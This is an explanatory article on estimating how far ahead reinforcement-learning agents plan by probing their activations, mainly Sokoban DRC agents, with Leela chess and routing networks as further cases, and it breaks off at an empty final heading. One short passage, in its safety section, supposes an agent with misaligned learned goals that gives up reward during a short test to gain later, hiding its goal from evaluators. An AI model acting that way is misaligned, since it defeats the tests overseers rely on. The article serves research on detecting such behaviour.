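# Measuring how far ahead an agent plans from what probes can decode

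## Planning horizons, probes and the agents that have been measured

An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps that its current computation takes into account. A simple chess program searches a fixed number of moves ahead, which its programmer can look up. A neural network that learned to play by trial and error has no such setting, so researchers have to estimate its horizon from its internal computations.

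One way to estimate an agent's planning horizon is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict a chosen label from a network's activations (the numbers its units output as it runs). If a probe accurately predicts the agent's move twenty steps from now, the present activations carry information about that future move. The decodable horizon is the largest number of steps at which the prediction still beats a stated threshold. It can be shorter than the planning horizon, because the network may encode a distant move in a form that a linear probe cannot pick up. It can also be longer, because a probe may correctly predict a distant move that the network never took into account if the situation left only one option.

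Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four target squares. The agent pushes a box one square by stepping into it, unless a wall or another box is in the way. It cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

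One of their handmade levels has a narrow corridor with a single entrance and a box and a target at the far end. The entrance square is also a target, with a second box next to it and the agent next to that box. One push puts the second box on the entrance target and earns a point immediately, but it also plugs the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box and the level becomes unsolvable. The correct play is to push the near box out of the way, which earns nothing right away. To prefer that move, an agent has to take account of a box that, in the longest versions, is behind fourteen squares of corridor.

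### The DRC agent

Bush and colleagues trained a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) on Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced this network in the 2019 DeepMind paper *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* to test whether a generic network could learn to behave like a planner even though nothing in its design imitates a search procedure. The DRC is model-free, meaning that it has no separate component for predicting the results of actions.

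An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory from each step to the next, with learned gates that control what the memory keeps. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a block with height, width and depth, and each update at a given position depends only on a small patch around it. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later dissection of a Sokoban DRC, each layer computes four gates with 3×3 filters and combines them into the new memory. In the agent of Bush and colleagues, the block measures 8×8×32, so every square of the board has 32 numbers of its own in every layer. A researcher probing what the network encodes about a square can therefore look at that square's numbers.

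The notation DRC(D,N) gives the number of layers D and the number of ticks N, a tick being one pass of computation through all the layers. DRC(3,3) makes three passes over its three layers before every move:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here i_t is the encoded picture of the board at step t, s_{t−1} is the memory from the previous step, and f is one tick. The network therefore applies a layer nine times between one move and the next. The memory persists from step to step, so work done on the first move remains available on the tenth. Information mostly travels about one square each time a layer runs, though a shortcut also feeds each layer a summary of the whole board.

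In experiments by Guez and colleagues, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the Sokoban test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network and 84% for I2A, an agent that simulates future moves with a learned model.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Bush and colleagues use a label called box push direction. For each square, it gives the direction in which the next box to leave that square will go (up, down, left or right), or "never" if no box leaves the square again before the episode ends. The label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let the trained agent play 3,000 levels, recorded its activations at every step, and worked out the labels from the finished games. This gave them about 107,000 recorded steps for training and another 26,000 from separate levels for testing.

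For each of the five classes, the probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k. It multiplies these by the 32 activations g at a square and adds up the products to get a score, l_k = w_k · g, then predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels and leaves the agent unchanged. The probe has only 160 parameters, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the activations. This observation baseline shows how much of the future such a probe can predict without the agent's computation.

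Scoring needs some care, because most squares of a Sokoban board see no further action. In the data on the agent's own movements, roughly four squares in five carry the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 80% of the time and know nothing. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For a single class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and F1 combines them:

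F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For example, when predicting from which side the agent will next enter a square, the observation baseline scores 0.90 on "never", 0.23 on "right" and zero on the other three directions, for an average of 0.23. The probe on the agent's last layer scores 0.98 on "never" and between 0.80 and 0.84 on each direction, for an average of 0.85. The gap is similar for box pushes, where probes on every layer exceed 0.86 and the baseline gets 0.25, according to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language account of the same work.

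F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for the same box directions. They treated each class as a yes-or-no question and computed one F1 from all the pooled answers. They also tested on the hardest set of levels, while Bush and colleagues used ordinary ones. Their score of 86.4% is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.86 above.

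### Leela, and agents that unroll a model

The strong chess engine Leela Chess Zero provides a test on a network that was not built for research. The engine normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only the policy network, which takes one position and returns a probability for every legal move. Without search, this network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

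The policy network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Where a language model has a token for each fragment of text, Leela has one for each of the 64 squares. Attention, which lets one token take in information from another, runs between squares in both directions. At the end, the score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at their squares, so they probed the activations there.

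Unlike the DRC agent, this network carries no memory from one position to the next, so any looking ahead must happen within a single pass through its fifteen layers. Jenner and colleagues measure distance in plies (single moves by one player) along the principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides. The third ply is the player's next move after the opponent has replied.

MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2020, belongs to a different family. It has an explicit world model, a learned component that predicts the results of actions, and it runs Monte Carlo tree search over that model before acting. AlphaZero also runs this search, but it uses the known rules of the game instead of a learned model. In such agents the simulated future is a separate object, so a researcher can compare what a probe decodes from the network with what the model simulated. An explicit model does not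 guarantee better play. Bush and colleagues cite results in which DRC agents beat MuZero at Sokoban.

### Three quantities that share a name

The word "horizon" turns up in this literature with at least three meanings, and for a single agent they can give three different answers.

The reward horizon comes from the training objective. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

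G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which people use as a rough count of the steps that matter. Both Sokoban teams trained their agents with γ = 0.97, which gives about 33 steps.

Discounting by 0.97 per step shrinks distant rewards gradually, with no cut-off. At thirty steps, the median length of a solution in the training levels, the 10-point bonus for finishing a level is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4.0, which is four times the single point for a greedy push. Leaving the smaller rewards aside, the bonus drops below 1 only at about 75 steps. The reward therefore gives an agent ample incentive to keep the corridor open, even when the corridor is fourteen squares long. The network may still not compute far enough ahead to act on that incentive. In examples with the longest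 corridor, Bush and colleagues' agent makes the greedy push unless it gets extra time to compute.

Search depth is the number of moves that an explicit search simulates. In the comparison by Guez and colleagues, I2A's search depth was 15, the length they set for its simulated futures. The depth of a tree search is harder to state as one number, because the search follows some lines much further than others. The DRC agent and Leela's policy network have no search depth in this sense. The DRC agent's nine layer applications per move measure computation, and nothing in its design ties them to a number of moves.

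The decodable horizon depends on the network, the probe, the test positions and the score the probe has to beat, and changing any of these can change the number. Taufeeque and colleagues put it at about 50 steps for box pushes. Their DRC(3,3) thus has a reward horizon of 33, no search depth, and a decodable horizon of about 50. The decodable horizon can exceed the reward horizon because a discounted reward shrinks with distance but never reaches zero.

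### Plans without search

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. This is a weak requirement, because any agent that will act has such a sequence. They also define a stricter notion, a *causally represented* plan. A plan is causally represented if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can extract the future actions from the agent's present activations, and if the agent's behaviour changes with the extracted plan when researchers edit those activations.

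Search, in their terms, means generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A driver following a memorised route has a plan but hasn't searched, which would require comparing routes before setting off. A decodable horizon of fifty steps is evidence about the length of a network's plan, but not about whether the network considered other plans.

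The two Sokoban teams lean towards different accounts of how the agents plan. Bush and colleagues saw decoded plans grow outwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and saw the agent drop routes that turned out to be blocked. They conclude that it has learned something close to a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none. The extra computation a level required also did not closely track the work done by A\*, a standard search algorithm. They think it more likely that the network improves a single plan by rules of thumb, but they have low confidence in this.

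Guez and colleagues tried to avoid the question by defining planning through behaviour. They said a planner copes with new situations, learns from little data and does better with more time to think. They also asked how to describe a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly without simulating anything. Probing that network would probably reveal a long decodable horizon too.

### Why the number matters

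Interest in measuring planning inside networks comes partly from AI safety. Taufeeque and colleagues connect their work to mesa-optimisers, systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Such a system's goals may differ from the objective its training rewarded, and the difference may not show until conditions change.

The planning horizon affects how hard that difference is to detect. Someone who watches only the first few moves of the corridor level might see the agent push a box away from the nearest target. An agent that means to fill every target would do that, and so might one that doesn't care about targets, so only a longer test can distinguish them. An agent that weighs outcomes fifty steps away can give up reward during a ten-step test to gain something later, in which case its score reveals little about its goal. A reliable estimate of the horizon would suggest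 how long such tests need to run, and underestimating it would be more dangerous than overestimating it. No one suspects the Sokoban agents of having hidden goals. Taufeeque and colleagues released theirs, a network of 1.29 million parameters, as a small, well-understood case to practise on.

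## From probe scores to a number of steps

Someone deciding how long to test an agent needs a single number of steps, but a probe produces a series of scores, one for each number of steps ahead. The same scores can give a planning horizon of ten steps or fifty, depending on how a researcher reduces them to one number.

### Building the accuracy curve

As with the Sokoban probes, a researcher first records the trained agent's activations z_t at every step t of many episodes. An episode is one attempt at a level, from start to finish. Researchers differ in what they save. Bush and colleagues saved each layer's memory after the last of the three ticks and probed the layers separately. Taufeeque and colleagues joined the activations of all three layers, which gave them 192 numbers per square, and dropped the first five steps of every episode because the agent's plan was still forming.

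Each z_t then needs a label y_{t,k} that describes what happens k steps later. The label comes from what the agent went on to do, even if it could have done something better. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) probed networks that solve the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) by adding one city at a time. For distance k, the label is the city that the same frozen network adds k steps later, even if a shorter trip would go elsewhere. Using labels from optimal trips would measure how much the network encodes about good solutions, rather than how far ahead it has settled its own trip.

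The probe in the routing study scores each unvisited city with a weighted sum of that city's 128 activations in a given layer, the same kind of sum the Sokoban probes use. Askari and colleagues train a separate probe for every layer and distance, so a low score at k = 20 can't result from using weights tuned for k = 2. This requires many probes, and a researcher who uses the test data to pick the best layer at each distance will get inflated scores. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided one version of this problem by using up to 50,000 steps for training, another 10,000 for deciding when to stop training, and a further 10,000 for the final score.

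The test data should come from whole episodes that were not used to train the probe. Successive boards of a Sokoban level differ by one move and share almost all of their future. If step 11 is in the training set and step 12 is in the test set, the probe is tested on nearly the same example it was trained on. Bush and colleagues tested on separate levels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their validation split as 20% of the timesteps, and if steps from one level fell on both sides of it, their score would be somewhat too high.

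The last step is to score the probe at each distance:

A(k) = correct predictions at distance k / n_k

where n_k is the number of test steps that have a label at distance k. Plotting A(k) against k gives the accuracy curve. Where one class is very common, macro F1 can take the place of accuracy.

Every point on the curve has a sampling error, which is easy to understate. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on language models to predict the token k positions ahead in ordinary text. With about 21,000 predictions, the 95% confidence interval around each score extends only half a percentage point either way. But those predictions come from 200 texts, and predictions within one text are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. An agent's steps within an episode are not independent either, so it is safer to resample whole episodes and see how much the curve moves.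 Ma and Rui do something similar in another experiment, where they resample whole pairs of prompts.

### Reducing the curve to one number

There are three common-sense ways to turn the curve into a number. The simplest sets a fixed mark m and takes the largest distance at which the probe still reaches it:

H_mark = largest k such that A(k) ≥ m

A fixed mark takes no account of how easy the prediction was. The second reduction therefore compares the probe with a baseline B(k), such as the observation baseline, and asks for a margin d:

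H_gap = largest k such that A(k) − B(k) ≥ d

The third adds up the whole gap between the two curves, out to the largest distance K that the researcher measured:

S = Σ (A(k) − B(k)), summed over k = 1, 2, …, K

The following numbers are invented to show how far apart these can be.

| Steps ahead, k | Probe, A(k) | Baseline, B(k) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
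| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The same agent has a decodable horizon of 10 steps if the threshold is 90%, 20 if it is 80%, and 50 if a gap of 0.2 over the baseline is enough.

The answers are also sensitive to small changes in the scores and thresholds. If the probe had scored 0.89 at ten steps, the 90% horizon would fall to 5, because nobody measured the distances between 5 and 10. Requiring a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.2 would cut the third answer from 50 to 20, or to 39 with linear interpolation between the last two points. The answer of 50 is a lower bound, since the gap is still wide enough at the last distance measured.

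The area is about 15 if straight lines fill in the missing distances. This means that if the probe and the baseline each guessed all of the next fifty moves, the probe would get about fifteen more right. The area doesn't show how far ahead the probe's advantage extends, because a perfect probe compared with a baseline that is always wrong for fifteen steps would give the same area as a constant advantage of 0.3 over fifty steps. Half of the area in this example also comes from between 20 and 50 steps, where there are only two measurements, so a researcher who stopped measuring at 20 would have reported about 7.5.

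The gap between the probe and the baseline is smaller at one step than at five, even though the probe scores higher at one step, because the one-step baseline of 0.60 leaves less room for improvement than the five-step baseline of 0.55. Reporting the largest k above the mark can mislead when the curve dips below the mark and later rises back above it. The last k before the first dip is a stricter choice, and it suits a plan that the agent has to carry out in order.

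Ma and Rui's probes show the second reduction on real data. Their baseline predicts from token frequencies alone. The probe's top-five accuracy falls steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it is indistinguishable from the baseline at every layer of the three models. The confidence interval sets the margin here. A larger test set narrows the interval, so a smaller gap then counts as a difference and the horizon can grow without any change in the model. A margin fixed in advance avoids this problem. The result is also specific to ordinary text. When the models complete rhyming couplets, a probe at the line break does far better at predicting the rhyme word, which comes eight tokens later on average.

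Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, raise a more basic objection to inferring a planning horizon from probe scores. A probe's loss depends on the probe's capacity and the target's inherent difficulty, as well as what the network encodes. In Sokoban, the agent's next move might be in any of four directions about equally often, while the level might nearly always be finished fifty steps from now. A probe could then score better at fifty steps than at one, even if it captured less information about the agent's plan.

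Their alternative is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They train a separate network to compress blocks of hidden states into a small set of codes, count how often each code for the prompt occurs together with each code for the later text, and calculate the mutual information from the counts. They then divide by the largest value in the same comparison, so the largest result is always 1, and they interpret only the trend within one setting. This method avoids training a supervised probe, but it doesn't produce a number of steps. Someone who needs one still has to choose a cutoff.

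### Which future the label describes

The curve depends just as much on how "the future" is defined. A time-indexed label records what happens exactly k steps from now, for example that the agent moves left on the seventh step. Each label has its own k, so probe accuracy can be plotted directly against k.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict their Sokoban agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe read a layer's entire memory and had 10,240 parameters. These probes beat the observation baseline, but not by much. Probes with 64 times fewer parameters had done far better on the square-indexed labels, which give the direction of the next movement on a particular square, whenever it happens. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan as routes on the board rather than as a list of moves such as left, left, up, right. A probe that finds two planned routes usually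 cannot tell which one the agent will follow first.

The two kinds of label could therefore give very different decodable horizons for the same agent. If the required margin is large, the horizon from the time-indexed curve could be zero even though this agent encodes whole routes.

A square-indexed label doesn't specify k, so the researcher has to recover it afterwards. For each box push, they go back k steps and check whether the probe had already marked that square with the right direction. Plotting the share of correct checks against k gives a curve from a single probe, and the fifty-step figure for Sokoban comes from such a curve.

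Such a curve includes only pushes that really happened, so it measures recall. Predicting pushes on squares where no box ever moves doesn't lower it, so the curve needs a precision figure beside it. The labels also cover only the next use of each square. If the agent pushes one box off a square at step 8 and another off the same square at step 30, the label describes the first push until step 8. The second push can therefore be counted only at distances of 22 steps or less, even if the agent had planned it from the start.

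Exact-sequence scoring is stricter than either. Chung and colleagues asked their predictors for the agent's next five actions and gave no credit unless all five were right. If a probe is right 95% of the time on each step and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so a score of 77% on five-step sequences and a score of 95% per step can describe the same probe. Over twenty steps the figure drops to 36%. Errors are rarely independent, though. An agent that takes an unexpected turn at step two will probably also be somewhere unexpected at step three. If all the errors fall in the same sequences, the five-step score stays at 95%, and if they never coincide it drops to 75%. Any comparison between a per-step curve and an exact-sequence score has to allow for that whole range.

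Chung and colleagues also used a looser label, which marks whether an event happens at any point in the next L steps. They painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. This label measures the planning horizon poorly, though it is a natural one to use for a deployed system. An event two steps away counts for both L = 5 and L = 50, so a probe with information about only the next few moves can still be right in some cases at L = 50.

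### Short episodes

Step t has a label at distance k only if the episode lasts until step t + k. An episode of T steps therefore contributes only its first T − k steps to the sample at that distance, and none once k reaches T.

In another invented case, 100 levels last 20 steps and 100 last 60. Short levels supply about a quarter of the labelled steps at k = 1, a sixth at k = 10, and none from k = 20 onwards. If long levels are harder to predict, the curve will drop around k = 20 because the mix of levels has changed, but the drop will look like the limit of the agent's planning horizon.

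The distortion can also make the agent seem to plan further ahead than it does. Taufeeque and colleagues report that once their agent has made a level unsolvable, it goes round in cycles until the 120-step time limit. With time-indexed labels for the agent's own moves, these failed episodes would supply a large share of the sample at long distances, and the probe would largely be predicting aimless circling. Labels for box pushes avoid this, because a circling agent pushes no boxes.

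Labels at long distances also come mostly from early in an episode. In a 60-step episode, only the first ten steps have a label at k = 50, and the plan is least developed at those steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the length and quality of the plan depend heavily on how close the agent is to the start or end of a level. When they compared steps on which the agent was pacing back and forth with steps on which it was not, they matched each pacing step with another step at the same point in an episode. A careful accuracy curve would similarly compare distances using steps from the same point in an episode.

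One remedy is to use the same steps at every distance, keeping only those with at least K steps left. With K = 50 in the invented case, this keeps ten steps from each long level and discards the short levels, so the curve is consistent but describes only long levels. The other remedy is to add a class for "the episode has ended", like the "never" class in square-indexed labels. This keeps every step, but the new class becomes the most common answer at long distances, so a probe can score well on plain accuracy there by predicting it.

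A decodable horizon also cannot be longer than the episode, and no remedy removes this last limit. The median solution to the ordinary Sokoban training levels is 30 steps, so an agent that solves them efficiently cannot show a horizon above 30 on half of them. A worse agent that wanders for a hundred steps could show a longer one. A fair comparison requires levels that are long for both agents, or a horizon stated as a share of the steps remaining.

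This problem mostly doesn't affect the routing networks, since every trip through 100 cities has the same number of steps. But fewer cities remain to choose from as the trip proceeds, so a random guess is right about 1% of the time at the start and 20% of the time when five cities are left. A baseline for these networks has to account for how much of the trip is complete.

### Unpredictable agents

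A probe can read a plan perfectly and still score badly, because its labels record what the agent did and not what it had planned. The clearest case is an agent that acts partly at random. Many reinforcement learning agents assign a probability to each action and then draw one. No probe, however large, can predict the draw, so its accuracy has a ceiling:

A(k) ≤ average over t of max_a P(a_{t+k} = a | z_t)

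The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely action k steps ahead, given the present activations, averaged over all steps. If the agent often gives two moves similar probabilities, this upper bound is low even at k = 1.

Small amounts of randomness add up when the labels are time-indexed. Suppose an agent follows a planned route of fifty moves, with a 3% chance of wasting a move at each step. One wasted move delays everything after it, so the agent is still on schedule after 20 steps with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, and after 50 steps with probability 22%. A time-indexed curve would fall steeply, even though the agent carries out the entire plan, slightly late. A delay barely affects square-indexed labels, since the box leaves the same square in the same direction. The pacing that Taufeeque and colleagues observed in their agent has the same effect on time-indexed labels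 without any randomness, because a two-step detour near the start delays every later action by two steps.

Researchers can remove the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, as Chung et al. and Askari et al. did. The result then describes the agent under that rule. If the deployed version draws its actions at random, its future is harder to predict than the measured curve suggests.

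An agent that always takes its most probable action can still change its plan. Chung and colleagues point out that MuZero runs a new search at every step, so it may not follow the line of play that its previous search favoured. Askari and colleagues report similar behaviour in LEHD, a routing network that encodes several steps ahead, takes the first and then revises the rest. In a Sokoban level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the probe at first shows a box going down and then right, but the agent later takes it another way. The scoring counts the first reading as a mistake, although the probe may have correctly decoded the agent's plan at that moment.

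This limit, unlike the one randomness sets, depends on the probe. If the agent and the game are both deterministic, the complete present state fixes everything that follows, including every change of plan, so a large enough probe could in principle simulate the agent's later computation and predict the revisions. A linear probe can only read the plan that is already there. If a share q(k) of the moves planned for k steps ahead survive until the agent makes them, a linear probe that reads the plan perfectly will score about q(k), plus a few hits by chance. For an agent that plans fifty steps ahead but revises half of its distant moves, the probe would score around 50% at that distance, well below any of the marks in the invented example.

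The labels also leave out futures that the agent considered but did not choose. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that language models keep information about correct continuations that they do not produce. If a probe is trained on the continuation that the model produced, finding the others does not raise its score.

Replaying the agent can separate some of these causes. A researcher can restore the agent and the game to the same saved step many times, run each copy for k steps, and count how often the copies agree. If they agree only 60% of the time at twenty steps, a probe score of 0.58 at that distance is close to the best possible. This check detects only randomness. A deterministic agent that abandons its plan will abandon it the same way in every replay, so the copies will agree perfectly while the probe's score stays low.

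## Sokoban: future box pushes decoded fifty steps ahead

The longest decodable horizon reported for a game agent without an explicit world model is fifty steps, in Sokoban. In the 2025 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that a linear probe predicts at least 90% of box moves fifty steps before they occur. They present this result in one sentence and one figure and never define what the 90% is a share of, so a reader has to infer it from how they built the probe.

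### The probe and its labels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) on ordinary levels and then recorded it playing about 3,400 hard ones. Guez and colleagues had built this hard set by training better and better DRC networks and keeping the levels those networks could not solve. A greedy strategy fails on these levels, so the agent has to plan further ahead than usual. The agent also fails more often on harder levels. It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels but only 76.6% of a medium set, which is easier than the hard one.

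For each square, the probe takes 192 numbers as input, 32 from the LSTM's output and 32 from its memory in each of the three layers. The probe is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute value of every weight to the training loss and so drives the less useful weights to zero.

Leaving out the first five steps of every episode probably raises the scores. The agent does most of its pacing in those steps, and at moments matched to the start of pacing, the box probe's F1 on hard levels was only 68%, even in episodes where the agent was not pacing.

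The box-direction label is the same as the box push direction that Bush and colleagues use, and the agent-direction label is its counterpart for the agent's own moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes for the order of events, and their scores differ widely:

| Probe | What it predicts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | Which way the next box to leave this square will go | 86.4% |
| Next box | Whether the agent will move the box on this square next | 74.2% |
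| Agent direction | Which way the agent will next leave this square | 72.3% |
| Next target | Whether the agent will next put a box on this square | 54.3% |

The direction scores pool yes-or-no answers over the possible classes. The paper doesn't specify whether "never" is one of them, but it almost certainly isn't. If the pool held all five classes, each mistake would count once as a false positive, for the class the probe chose, and once as a false negative, for the true class, so precision, recall and F1 would all equal accuracy. In the data of Bush and colleagues, about 93% of squares have no further pushes, so a probe that always answered "never" would be 93% accurate, and a trained probe that scored 86.4% would do worse than that. The score makes sense only if it covers just the four directions, which appear as arrows on the board.

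### From an arrow to a distance in time

How far ahead an arrow predicted a push is known only when a box leaves the arrow's square. In an invented example, the agent solves a level in 66 steps, and at step 10 the probe draws arrows on 14 squares. After that, boxes leave 12 squares, and the arrow pointed the right way on 11 of them. One of these 11 pushes happens at step 34 and another at step 60, so the arrows at step 10 predicted them 24 and 50 steps ahead. The agent can push only one box per step, so step 10 gives at most one test case at any exact distance.

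Suppose also that the probe's three wrong arrows are on squares that no box ever leaves. The curve can't include these arrows because there is no push to count back from. The 90% must therefore be recall, meaning the share of the agent's pushes that the probe had already marked correctly fifty steps earlier. This fits the figure's caption. The 90% also can't cover every push, since a push at step 20 has no moment fifty steps before it.

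The paper's main text is less specific than the caption. It describes predictions "up to 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy", which could also mean an average over all distances from one to fifty steps. Such an average would combine many easy predictions about the next few pushes with a few about distant ones, so accuracy at fifty steps alone could be below 90%. The rest of this section follows the caption.

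Squares that boxes use more than once cause another ambiguity. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box on, removes it, pushes the other on, and repeats this indefinitely. Fifty steps before a late push in this cycle, the probe's arrow on that square may well have pointed the right way, but only because an identical push was a few steps away. Counting this as a correct fifty-step prediction would be a mistake. Counting only the next use of each square avoids the problem, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't specify whether their figure does this. They say such levels are rare, so the effect is probably small.

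### What the false arrows cost

In the invented episode, recall is 11 out of 12, or 92%, while precision is 11 out of 14, or 79%. The F1 score is 85%, close to the real probe's 86.4%. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many of the real probe's arrows are false. For a given F1 and recall, precision is

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

With an F1 of 86.4% and a recall of 90%, precision is 83%, so about one arrow in six is wrong. If recall is 95%, precision falls to 79%, and about one in five is wrong. Both estimates assume that the F1 score and the curve come from the same episodes, and that recall at shorter distances is at least as high as at fifty steps.

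Bush and colleagues report precision and recall separately for their own agent on ordinary levels. In the middle layer, both are between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four push directions, so roughly one arrow in twelve is wrong. They also trained a simpler probe that predicts only whether a box will leave a square again. It scored only slightly better than the probe that also predicts direction, so most of the mistakes are about whether a push will happen at all. A recall curve counts the pushes that the probe missed, which are half of these mistakes, but not the pushes it wrongly predicted.

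This matters most when the agent fails. Suppose the agent has planned ten more pushes at step 20, then traps a box against a wall at step 30, so none of the ten pushes happens. The probe's ten arrows are all false, but they don't lower the curve. The count therefore leaves out levels where a long plan failed and keeps those where it worked. That omission could be large on a set of levels chosen because DRC networks fail them.

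Taufeeque and colleagues don't report false arrows by distance, and the label doesn't let them do so directly. They could have reported the share of arrows at each moment that later came true, grouped by the number of steps left in the episode. This would have shown whether arrows drawn fifty steps before the end were as reliable as those drawn ten steps before it.

### How many episodes last that long

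A fifty-step horizon is very hard to measure on ordinary levels because episodes are usually too short. The data leave out the first five steps, so an episode must last at least 56 steps to provide even one test case at a distance of fifty. An ordinary level with the median solution of 30 steps can test distances only up to 24. Bush and colleagues' recordings of ordinary levels average about 36 steps per episode in the training data and 26 in the test data, even including failed episodes that ran to the time limit.

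Hard levels take longer to solve, which is one reason to use them. Taufeeque and colleagues report neither the distribution of episode lengths nor the number of pushes behind the point at fifty steps. The time limit of 120 steps caps the distance at 114. Failed episodes mostly run to that limit, but they add little because the agent spends much of them circling. The test cases at fifty steps must therefore come mainly from long levels on which the agent was still making progress after step 55, and these may be a small and unusual part of the set. The reported margin of error, 0.1 percentage points, applies to the F1 score over all distances and does not show how uncertain the score at fifty steps is.

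The claim is also a lower bound, because it gives a distance at which recall is still at least 90% but not one at which recall falls below 90%.

One comparison in the same paper is a ResNet, a feed-forward network with 3.07 million parameters. It has no memory between steps, so it has to work out its plan anew on every move. Its box-direction probe scored an F1 of 84.5% and predicted 80% of moves fifty steps ahead. Its decodable horizon is therefore shorter than fifty steps at a 90% threshold, but both networks reach fifty at an 80% threshold. The ten-point gap is only a rough comparison, because the ResNet figures come from medium levels, of which it solves about 60%, and from a probe with 1,024 inputs. Still, the result shows that an agent can have a long decodable horizon without remembering a plan from one step to the next.

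The box-direction probe for the other network, DRC(1,1), scored 72.3% on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the probe predicts the next few pushes well and distant ones noticeably worse, and conclude that this network is limited to short-term planning.

### Fifty steps of play and the length of a plan

A push can be fifty steps away in time but only a short distance away on the board. A level has four boxes, and the agent usually needs to walk between them. If it deals with them one after another, the fourth box may not move until step 50, even if its whole route is only five squares long. The last push of that route puts the box on a target, so the network can find it by working back one square from the target, without simulating the steps before it.

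*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* provides some evidence that single routes are much shorter than fifty squares. The network it studies, also a DRC(3,3) from Taufeeque and colleagues, extends a route one square at a time, and the signal weakens as the route gets longer. On an enlarged 40×40 level, the signal faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed.

The probe could therefore decode pushes fifty steps ahead on a normal board because the network holds several short routes at once, some of which the agent won't use until much later. This is still planning in the sense that the network stores future actions, and the agent needs it to avoid blocking the fourth box with the first. But it differs from working out a sequence of fifty dependent moves, and the recall figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

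### Why pushes are easier to predict than footsteps

The gap between 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent's own movements is an average over all distances. Bush and colleagues also found higher scores for boxes in every layer of their agent. In the middle layer, macro F1 was 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent.

Part of the 14-point gap may come from a difference in labels. Taufeeque and colleagues predict the direction in which the agent will leave a square, while Bush and colleagues predict the direction from which it will arrive. When Bush and colleagues tried both, the arrival label gave moderately better scores with probes that read a single square.

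A more important reason is that the agent's path depends on the order in which it pushes the boxes. Four boxes that don't get in each other's way can be pushed in 24 different orders. The box arrows are the same in all 24, but the agent's walks between boxes differ. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the box arrows leave out both the order and these walks, so they aren't a complete plan. The scores of 74.2% for the next box and 54.3% for the next target suggest that the order is also harder to decode.

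Even when the order is fixed, the agent can often choose between equally good routes. In an open area, six shortest paths lead to a square two steps down and two steps right. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built by hand, the agent could reach the far side of a box by two equally good routes. It took three steps right, then turned back and went left. A probe that correctly decoded the first intention would have mispredicted the agent's movements, but the probe's prediction for the box would have been unaffected.

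Pacing adds movements that are not part of any plan for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a pacing cycle, but its F1 was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting yes. If current pacing can barely be decoded from the activations, future pacing is unlikely to be decodable.

The network's internal wiring also supports this. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the network first computes routes for the boxes, then copies them to the parts that represent the agent's movement. The copy is shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. When the agent walks from one box to another, there is no box route to copy, so the network has to compute the walk separately.

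### Predicting the action at a given step

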